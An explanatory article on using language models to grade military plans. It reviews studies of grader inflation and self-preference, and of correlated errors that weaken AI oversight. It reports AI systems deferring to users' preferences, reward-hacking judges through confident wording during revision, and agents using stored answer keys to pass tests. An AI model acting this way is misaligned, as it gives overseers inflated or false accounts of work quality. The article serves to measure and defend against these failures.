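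The next such exercise could produce a real measurement with little extra work if someone recorded, for each turn, the model's predicted losses before any correction next to the losses from the tables. An ordinary program should calculate the table losses, since Military Strategy Magazine reports that language models were unreliable at computation in experiments with Army staff officers.

The staff also has to agree on its assumptions before it calls a prediction optimistic. In the college's other trial, also published in Small Wars Journal, the attackers' predicted combat power fell from 75% to 70% when only the air support was weak, and to 65% when only the artillery was weak. Officers who disagree about how strong the artillery is will therefore disagree about whether the model is biased.

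### Why a grader marks too high

One likely cause is deference to the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *FIGS* (2026) scores this behaviour over a whole conversation. A judge finds the strongest sentence that supports the user's favoured claim, then considers the effect of deleting it. The fault is minor if the recommendation would stay the same and more serious if the reader would reach a different conclusion, and later hedging does not improve the score.

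A staff can run a simpler test by submitting the same plan in two new conversations and mentioning in only one that the commander prefers it. The difference in scores, averaged over enough plans and repeat runs to reduce the noise, measures how much the grader defers to the commander's preference. Nobody seems to have published such a test on military plans.

Graders also score polished work too highly when its reasoning is unsound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. An expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but a model gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming. Another program silently discarded every error, and the model described this as defensive. The model had identified the fault but counted it as a strength, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not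 have helped. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal examination, similarly reports that GPT-4o's marks were close to the examiners' for style but much higher for substance.

Confident claims seem to raise the scores that models give more than elegant prose does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 papers submitted to an AI conference while keeping their methods and results. Five models then reviewed every version. Emphasizing the evidence more raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and emphasizing it less lowered the score by 0.30. More cautious claims of novelty lowered it by 0.35, while more sophisticated vocabulary raised it by only 0.02. Some of these score changes may be fair, because the rewriters could alter how the papers presented their results. But a planner who admits that a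 bridge might not bear tanks could still score lower than one who leaves out the doubt.

Finally, a label naming a text's author can change its score. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o picked the first of two stories 78% of the time when it was labelled as human-written and the second as written by a language model. When the labels were swapped, that fell to 62%. The difference was smaller for factual explanations, where it picked the first 45% and 41% of the time. A grader's written reasons may not reveal this influence, so *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) counts how often judges mention the label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that most judges scored a text higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who wrote it.

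Removing names will not fix a grader that scores all work too high. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet's work 9.02 with the name showing and 8.90 without it.

### Why scores climb when a plan is revised for the same grader

Suppose a drafting model revises a plan, a grader scores it, and the staff keeps every change that raises the score. One change adds a second supply route, which raises both the plan's real quality and its score by 0.5. Another replaces "the bridge may hold" with "the bridge will hold", which lowers the quality by 0.3 but raises the score by 0.4. After both changes, the score has risen by 0.9 but the quality by only 0.2. Each further round gives the drafting model another chance to find wording that the grader overrates.

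Grading errors cause this problem when they depend on what a plan contains, because revision can exploit them. A grader that is too generous to every plan by the same amount would not cause it. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised and scored college application essays over five rounds. Its scores for the original essays were close to those of human readers but then rose well above them, and the human scores fell in the last round. Another copy of the model, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. GPT-4 inflated its scores less.

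Using a fresh conversation for the final grade is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot remove a weakness that the grader has in every conversation. In one system that Wahi describes, an automatic optimiser learned to fill explanations with terms that a judge rewarded. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at identifying faults.

Revision improves some work, and *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) helps separate real gains from apparent ones. Seven models wrote projects, received grades and comments, and revised twice. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, but about half of the change from round to round was within the grader's noise. The share of projects that ran without errors, which a program checked, rose only from 73% to 79%, and it reached 80% when the writers revised without feedback.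 Feedback did improve the scores from other graders, which averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without, excluding one weak writer.

Koike-Akino and colleagues likewise found that much of the rise in scores occurred even without the judge's comments. Over four rounds, their fastest drafting model's score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the comments and to 6.33 without them. They warn that a higher score from the judge does not mean that an attorney would see an improvement.

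Later rounds of revision usually add less. In the study by Li and colleagues, most of the score gain from rewriting papers came in the first two passes, and *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found little benefit after the first pass when a model revised its own answers. One or two rounds are probably enough for a plan. The final check should come from officers and fixed calculations, because even a different grader may share the first one's errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) scored its revisions with programs so that shared errors would not count as improvement.

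### Correcting inflated scores

Suppose experts give a set of plans an average score of 5.8, the model gives the same plans an average of 7.1, and the pass mark is 6. The simplest correction is to subtract the difference of 1.3 from every model score. A plan that the model scored at 6.5 then gets 5.2 and fails. Raising the model's pass mark to 7.3 would have the same effect.

This works only if the model separates weak plans from strong ones. Both graders below average 7.1, but only grader A does so.

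| Plan | Experts | Grader A | A corrected | Grader B | B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Middling | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Strong | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

After the correction, grader B fails all three plans, including the strong one. Stretching its scores from a range of 0.2 points to the experts' 3.6 would not make it reliable, because this multiplies every difference by 18 and turns a random variation of 0.1 into an error of 1.8 points.

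Model graders often avoid the ends of the scale, as they did in several studies cited in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). Such a grader scores weak plans too high and strong ones too low, so its average may still match the experts' exactly.

Each criterion needs its own correction. The patent results show how much the criteria can differ:

| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Model minus attorney |
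|---|---|---|
| Quality of the figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Completeness of the technical description | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Strength against a patent examiner's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Strength of the legal claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |

Subtracting 2.61 from the scores for figures should make them fairly useful. The scores for legal claims need almost no correction on average, but they barely help identify which draft has the stronger claims. These results come from only 22 drafts.

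The correction is an estimate. If it rests on 25 plans, and the gap between model and experts varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true average gap plausibly lies between about 0.7 and 1.9. A model score of 7.5 is then corrected to between 5.6 and 6.8, so an officer should read that plan. The gap on individual plans will vary more widely than the average does.

A calibration may also fail on new material. Wahi tuned a grader of computer code until it matched the experts' scores on 80% of a 15-item set, but it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on the full set of 54. Another model had supplied most of those reference scores, so the drop is not purely a loss of agreement with people. A calibration can also fail as drafts are revised. The judge of the college essays needed almost no correction on early drafts and a large one on later drafts, so a staff that bases its correction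 on first drafts will correct too little for plans that have been revised several times.

### Testing the remedies

**Deliberately bad plans.** The staff can write a sound plan and one with a fatal fault, such as a river crossing without boats or bridges, and produce a polished and a plain version of each. A grader that scores the polished bad plan above the plain sound one is rewarding style. The test should also include some obviously bad submissions, because several of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to many trivia questions. One of those judges agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers.

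As with planted faults, the model must not have access to the answer key. In Wahi, agents that found stored answers scored 100% on a set of contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access. Their use of the answers was evident because they passed a badly written case that they could not have passed honestly.

**Anchored examples** are graded samples that show the model what a given score means. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends including an answer that deserves full marks. For plans, a failing example with the officers' reasons attached is just as useful. The judge of the college essays had two scored samples, but its scores still became inflated during revision.

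The grader should quote the passage behind each mark and give its reasons before the number. Wahi tightened a rubric over four rounds without a lasting gain in exact agreement with the reference scores. Asking for the reasons first then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The benefit may be smaller for models that already reason before they answer.

Requiring evidence can also make a grader harsher without making it better at telling good work from bad. Li and colleagues tried a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation. The average score fell by 1.36 points, but the papers stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.86), and the reviewers remained about as sensitive to wording. For a staff, such a prompt may do little more than lower every score by the same amount.

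Fixed rules are safer for faults that a program can detect. If a plan has no fuel for the return journey, the software can cap its score however highly the grader scores the rest. The software has to apply the cap because Wahi found that writing caps into the grader's instructions brought no improvement.

### When a harsh critic invents problems

Telling a critic to be ruthless may reduce the number of faults it misses, but it can also produce trivial or imaginary ones. Asking for ten faults in a plan that has four can lead the model to make up the other six. A harsh judge can also give minor faults too much weight. Wahi describes a contract with a forbidden three-year term and a stray semicolon. The system under test correctly reported the term, but the judge failed the system for not reporting the semicolon.

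How often harsh prompts lead models to invent faults in military plans is unknown, but a staff can find out with the planted-fault test. It should run the neutral and the harsh prompt on the same altered plans, and on the originals. Suppose the results for a plan with ten planted faults are:

| Prompt | Planted faults found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 | 5 |
| Harsh | 7 | 20 |

The harsh prompt finds one more real fault but also produces 15 false findings, which take an hour and a half to check at six minutes each. Finding the extra fault justifies that time if it would have stopped the operation, but not if it was a misnumbered annex.

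## Checking whether the grader favours its own writing

A grader can give fair scores on average and still overrate plans from one source. The risk is greatest when a model grades plans it drafted, for example when a staff asks it to choose between its own course of action and one that officers wrote. A higher score for its own plan does not prove bias, though, because the plan may be better.

### Separating bias from quality

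Self-preference is the part of the difference that quality does not explain. Measuring it requires scores from experts, or from unrelated judges, for the same plans:

self-preference = (model's score for its own plans − experts' score for them) − (model's score for other plans − experts' score for them)

Suppose a model gives its own plans an average score of 8.0 and other plans 6.5, while officers give the same two sets 7.2 and 6.0. The model scores its own plans 1.5 points higher than the others, but the officers also score them 1.2 points higher. The model's self-preference is therefore (8.0 − 7.2) − (6.5 − 6.0) = 0.3 points. Subtracting the second bracket removes the model's general leniency, measured by how much higher it scores other plans than the officers do.

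The formula can mislead if the model uses a narrower range of scores than the experts do. Suppose the model gives every plan 4 plus 0.4 times the experts' score. If the experts give the model's own plans 5 and other plans 7, the model gives them 6.0 and 6.8. The formula then returns (6.0 − 5) − (6.8 − 7) = 1.2, although the model scores every plan by the same rule.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) avoided this error by fitting a line that predicts a judge's scores from human scores, then measuring how far the judge's scores for its own answers lay above that line. Nine models answered 596 requests, and three trained people scored each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. This method is the better choice for a staff with enough plans, but the simple formula is adequate when the plans are of similar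 quality.

### How much of the effect is bias

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that some models seemed to favour their own chatbot answers more than human judges did. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the models best at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them most. They measured this preference by comparing the scores a model gave its own work with those it gave others' work, which doesn't separate bias from real differences in quality.

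Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give an example of how this goes wrong. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. It slightly underrated itself, since three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. But Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so comparing Qwen's verdicts with Llama's alone would wrongly suggest that Qwen favoured its own writing.

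Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models than in large ones. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points. But a judge too weak to tell which answer is better would choose its own about half the time, even if its answers were nearly always worse, so weak judgement could produce a gap like this without any self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation with a control. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge is merely confused, it should favour the replacement as often as it favoured its own answer. When they reused data from Chen and colleagues, among others, the ranking of small and large models reversed.

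| Judge | Chance it gives its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's choices were close to chance. The largest of the three made fewer errors, but more of them came from favouring its own answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. The unrelated models that decided which answer was worse could have been wrong, and most of the models tested as judges are now old.

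Studies of newer models also disagree about the size of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score their own and one another's choices without names attached. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, and removed two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, average self-preference was 0.003 points. A plan contains prose, which these choices did not, so a model grading plans has more opportunity to favour its own style.

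Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired ordinary written answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of 10. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and compared this with how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, 8 favoured themselves, 9 favoured others and 3 showed no clear preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answer 56.6% of the time against a baseline of 34.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. Three human experts agreed with about 80% of the judgements on which answers were equally good, so some of these preferences may reflect real differences in quality.

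The closest match to a plan checklist comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They looked only at checklist items that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them:

ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own work ÷ share wrongly passed in unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas", most of the 12 judges had ratios close to 1. For computer code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. The overall effect was smaller than this suggests, since GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all items. Part of the ratio could also be explained by GPT-5 writing better code with subtler errors, but the ratio was still 7 or more in three of four groups of equally difficult cases.

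On medical answers, where the criteria leave more to judgement, GPT-5 scored its own over 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after correction for how harshly it grades in general. The panel included another OpenAI model, which probably made the bias look smaller than it is. Self-preference was more likely on items that deduct points for a fault than on items that award points. Checklists like the one in *MA-Bench* penalise specific mistakes, so an officer or an unrelated model should check those items first.

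Self-preference also depends on how the model grades. In tests of open models, Pombal and colleagues found it much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when the judge used a checklist or scored each answer alone. Direct comparison is still better at separating plans of similar quality, so a staff may want to use it when all the plans come from one source and use a checklist when the sources differ. Yang and colleagues had models choose a winner on each of five qualities and then took the majority, which reduced the bias of the most affected models by 31.5% on average.

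The bias depends on the model and the task, and some models score their own work too low, so no single figure from this research can be applied to a plan grader. Banning every model from grading its own drafts could therefore remove a good grader. A strong model that is usually accurate could still have a large bias when it grades its own drafts, so its general accuracy is not enough reason to trust it there.

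### Models from the same family

Using a large model to draft and a smaller one from the same developer to grade does not remove the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models compare one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Models in all four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the verdicts of human judges who did not know which model had written each answer.

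This study also shows that a judge's raw scores can easily mislead, because some model families write better answers than others. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and other families' answers about 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points. Yi judges gave Yi answers and others almost equal support, about 50%, and so seemed unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The other three families' judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%. Compared with those scores, Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points.

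Familiar wording may explain much of this. Each word fragment in an answer from a model in the judge's own family was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They warn that this does not prove predictability causes the preference, since something else could make the same text both more predictable and more likely to be preferred.

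Other studies find that model families differ in how much they favour their own members. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test in code by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as in code by unrelated models. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its smaller relative was 1.6. *Preference Leakage* (2025) also counts models as related if a developer trained one on the other's output, which their brand names may not reveal. A staff that trains a small grader on a large model's reviews should therefore not treat the two as independent.

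### Hiding who wrote the plan

A staff should still remove the author's name, since a label alone can shift a score. In *Self- and Other-Labels*, the gap between an "own" label and an "other" label averaged 0.43 points out of 7 for story choices. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but lowered the feasibility score, so it could raise or lower a plan's score depending on the criterion.

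A model may still recognise its own style without a label. When Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether they had written each piece of code, the judges favoured their own code only when they recognised it. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the code they recognised and 0.72 for the rest of their code.

Disguising an answer's style seems to reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replaced two words in each answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut one small model's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points and a larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. But some of what these methods reduce may not have been self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the synonym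 study's basic comparison with three models, and two of them showed no self-preference after the control.

Rewording a plan to hide its authorship can change its meaning. "Seize" and "secure" are different tasks in US doctrine, and so are "destroy" and "neutralize". A model that rewrites the whole plan could also change a time or a grid reference. It is safer to put every plan into the same template, with the same headings, order and length limit, and leave the wording of tasks alone. This will hide less, so a staff still has to measure the remaining bias.

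### The judges of *WARBENCH* and their own plans

*WARBENCH* averages marks from three models to produce its tactical score, and it also tested those three models. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.82 out of 1 when it reasoned before answering, an improvement of 0.03, so its ordinary score was about 0.79. The same subtraction gives 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a judge.

Each judge accounts for a third of the average. If GPT-5.4 Pro overrated its own plans by 0.06 compared with Gemini's, that would add 0.06 ÷ 3 = 0.02 to its score, which is its whole lead over Gemini. DeepSeek-V3.2, another judge, has a similarly small lead over Qwen3.5-397B, which was not a judge (about 0.71 to 0.69). Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.84, has a much safer lead over Gemini, because it would have had to overrate its own plans by about 0.21 to account for the gap.

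The paper does not show that any judge did this. An error of 0.06 is conceivable, since GPT-5 overrated itself by more than 0.04 on the same scale in the medical test, but GPT-5 is an older model and the task was different. The legal verdicts are somewhat less vulnerable because they are decided by majority vote, so a judge's verdict on its own plan affects the result only when the other two judges disagree with each other.

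Rescoring each contestant without its own judge would test whether that judge favours its own writing. The same two judges must score both sides of each comparison, because dropping a lenient judge from only one side would unfairly lower that side's average. The marks below are invented, but their averages match the reported scores.

| Plans by | GPT's mark | Claude's mark | DeepSeek's mark | Average of three | Average without GPT |
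|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In this example GPT's lead disappears. If GPT still led by 0.02 in the real marks, its own vote would not be the reason. The researchers presumably have these marks already, so the check would take almost no work.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had to grade a related model, DeepSeek R1, so the researchers compared its scores with those of Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges' scores differed by 0.128 on R1's answers and by 0.114 to 0.122 on other models' answers. These gaps are too similar to suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the related model on that task, although it strongly favoured its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues.

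### A cross-grading test for a staff

A staff can measure self-preference on its own kind of plan if it has two drafting models and some officers:

1. Choose a set of past exercise missions and have model A, model B and officers each write a plan for every mission from the same documents.
2. Put all the plans into one template and remove anything that identifies the author.
3. Have both models score every plan in a new conversation, with the same rubric.
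4. Have officers who wrote none of the plans score them too.
5. Average the scores by author and grader.

Suppose the averages are:

| Plans written by | Model A's score | Model B's score | Officers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Officers | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

It is better to read this table across each row than down each column, because the plans in a row stay the same and only the grader changes. Model A scores its own plans 1.1 points above model B's, but the officers also prefer A's plans, by 0.6, so some of that gap may reflect better plans. Compared with the officers, model A scores its own plans 1.0 higher and everyone else's 0.5 higher, so its self-preference is 0.5. Model B scores its own plans 0.4 higher and everyone else's 0.3 higher, so its self-preference is 0.1.

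The staff need the officers' scores to measure each model's self-preference separately. Without them, the staff would know only that A scores its own plans 1.1 higher than B's, while B scores A's plans only 0.5 higher than its own. The difference of 0.6 is the sum of the two models' self-preference, and their scores alone don't show how much belongs to each.

The plans written by officers also test whether the models favour machine-written prose in general. Both models could grade each other's plans accurately but mark the officers' plans too low. A staff that tested the models only against each other would miss this bias, which would matter whenever an officer's plan competed with a machine's.

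A small test will detect only a large bias. If the measured preference varies from mission to mission with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test with 20 missions estimates the average preference to within about 0.7 points, and one with 100 missions to within about 0.3. The 0.5-point preference in the example could therefore be due to chance if the test used only 20 missions.

If the test finds a clear bias, the simplest response is to have model B grade any competition that includes a plan by model A. A panel of models may reduce the bias without removing it. In the code test by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models cut the ratio for GPT-5's work from 20 to about 4, where 1 would mean no bias.

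### When only one model is available

On a classified network with only one approved model, that model may have to both draft plans and grade them. If it wrote all three courses of action, its bias towards its own writing should raise their scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking mostly intact. The bias matters more when an officer wrote one of the options or heavily rewrote one of the model's drafts. In those cases the model should not decide between the plans, though it can still list their faults for an officer to check.

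Self-preference can also undermine a pass mark, because the extra points can let a weak plan pass. The staff should set the mark using officers' scores for plans that this model wrote. A mark based on human-written plans would correct for leniency but not for self-preference.

Self-preference is another reason to grade in a new conversation, because in the conversation where the model wrote the plan, the plan is in effect labelled as its own. More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort did not reduce it, and Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects.

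A second model from the same family as the grader helps, but not as much as an unrelated one. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen judge's accuracy fell to 66.5% when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. A checker from the same family raised it to 74.0%, but a checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias tested.

The staff can still run most of the cross-grading test. Another model can write plans for unclassified exercise missions on an ordinary network, and the staff can then transfer the text to the classified network if security rules allow. The approved model grades those plans alongside its own and the officers', and the officers score them all. This fills model A's column and the officers' column in the table, which is enough to calculate the approved model's self-preference.

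## When the drafting and reviewing models share the same errors

A reviewing model that doesn't favor the drafting model's work can still add little, because it may miss the same faults. Hiding which model wrote the plan or correcting the pass mark doesn't prevent this. If neither model has learned that a certain type of bridge cannot carry a tank, the reviewer will approve a plan to send a tank across one, however strict its grading.

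### How many faulty plans get through

Suppose 20 of 100 plans contain a fatal fault. A reviewer with a miss rate of 25% lets 5 of them through. If it shares the drafting model's blind spots and misses 60%, it lets 12 through:

- 20 × 0.25 = 5
- 20 × 0.60 = 12

A test with planted faults can overrate a reviewer that resembles the drafting model. An officer who plants faults picks ones that officers know about, and the reviewer might miss only 25% of those. The same reviewer could easily miss 60% of the faults that the drafting model leaves in a plan, because those are faults that a similar model failed to catch while writing.

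A second reviewer helps only if it misses different faults. If two reviewers each have a miss rate of *m*, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss a fault is:

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the chance for two independent reviewers, and the second is the extra overlap. With a miss rate of 25%, the results are:

| Correlation | Both miss | Faulty plans let through, out of 20 |
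|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 25% | 5 |

If two reviewers each miss 25% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 15.6% of faults will get past both. A fault that the first reviewer misses therefore has a 62.5% chance (15.6 ÷ 25) of getting past the second, compared with 25% for faults overall.

### How alike the errors of different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer shared more of their wrong answers.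 More accurate models did too, even after the researchers adjusted for developer and size.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same error when both are wrong, whereas the *r* in the formula measures how often both are wrong together. Both matter for review. A reviewer that works out the same wrong march time as the drafting model will miss the error. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

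*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of overlap in a single measure of similarity. The measure uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. Two unrelated models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

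When models judged free-text answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to answers from models similar to themselves, and accuracy explained only part of the difference. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

### Whether stronger models err more alike

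Most of the evidence so far suggests that drafting and reviewing models share errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same with much newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had models choose the better of two answers in datasets that record which one is better. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each group's average accuracy and correlation.

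| Dataset | Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Two judges both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers | Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% |
| General answers | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 5% |
| Safety of answers | Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 19% |
| Safety of answers | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 21% |

Strong models make so few errors on general answers that two of them are rarely both wrong, even though their errors are highly correlated. They lose this advantage on safety, where they are wrong much more often. A high correlation therefore does the most harm on tasks where strong models still make many errors. In a military plan, those tasks are probably judgements about the enemy more than calculations of march times.

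Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. The error correlation averaged 0.42 between strong models from different developers on general answers, and was 0.40 between Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a strong model and a small open one. Item difficulty did not explain the pattern, and the cause remains unknown.

Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels in the datasets. If a dataset labels the worse answer as better, every model that judges correctly counts as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among small models' errors, but a few wrong labels could matter more for models that err on only 8% of items.

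Models may share errors even more when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of older GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. An estimate of what the enemy will do next is also a forecast, so agreement among three models may be little better evidence than one model's estimate.

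### Why a larger panel helps less than its size suggests

A common estimate of how many independent judges a panel of *n* models is worth is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

On general answers, the three strong models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

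The average correlation between pairs of reviewers also doesn't show how often the whole panel misses the same fault. If three reviewers each miss 25% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, all three could miss as few as 6.3% of the faults or as many as 15.6%, depending on how their misses overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. No vote among the models could correct those errors, though the figure rests on only 17 problems.

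A panel can even do worse than its best member, as the panel in the clinical study did. A staff also cannot rely on disagreement as a warning, because it was not a useful one in Epstein's exercise.

### Models checking their own plans

Early research on self-review used puzzles in which a program can prove whether a plan works. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand has to move blocks into a given arrangement but can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

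Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for 100 such puzzles, review them and try again up to 15 times. It solved 40 puzzles without review, 55 with its own review and 88 when a checking program called VAL reviewed the plans instead. After self-review, 45 plans were still wrong, and GPT-4 had judged 38 of them valid.

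The 84% figure overstates GPT-4's usual miss rate. The process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the wrong plans it approved were the ones most likely to remain. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 500 Blocksworld plans, and GPT-4 approved 64 of the 345 wrong ones, or 19%.

GPT-4 made the opposite error on other puzzles. It rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions to a problem similar to map colouring, and reviewing its own answers cut its success rate there from 16% to 2%. Using an external program to check answers improved results on every puzzle. On three of the four, asking GPT-4 for new answers until the program accepted one worked about as well as giving it detailed criticism, so most of the benefit came from having a reliable check.

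Those results are now history, and part of the problem was the prompt. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave models from 2024 the rules of the puzzle and three instructions for each action in the plan:

1. Find the conditions that the action requires.
2. Check whether they hold at that point.
3. Write down the situation after the action.

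With this method and a vote among five reviews of each plan, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. A perfect checker would have raised it to 91.5%. On larger puzzles, a single review with these instructions raised success from about 56% to 79.5%, while a general request to evaluate the plan carefully raised it only to 57.5%. The most common error was still approving wrong plans.

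A staff can use the same three steps. If a plan has tanks crossing a river at 0600, the reviewer should list what the crossing requires, such as a finished bridge that can carry them, and look for an earlier action that meets each requirement.

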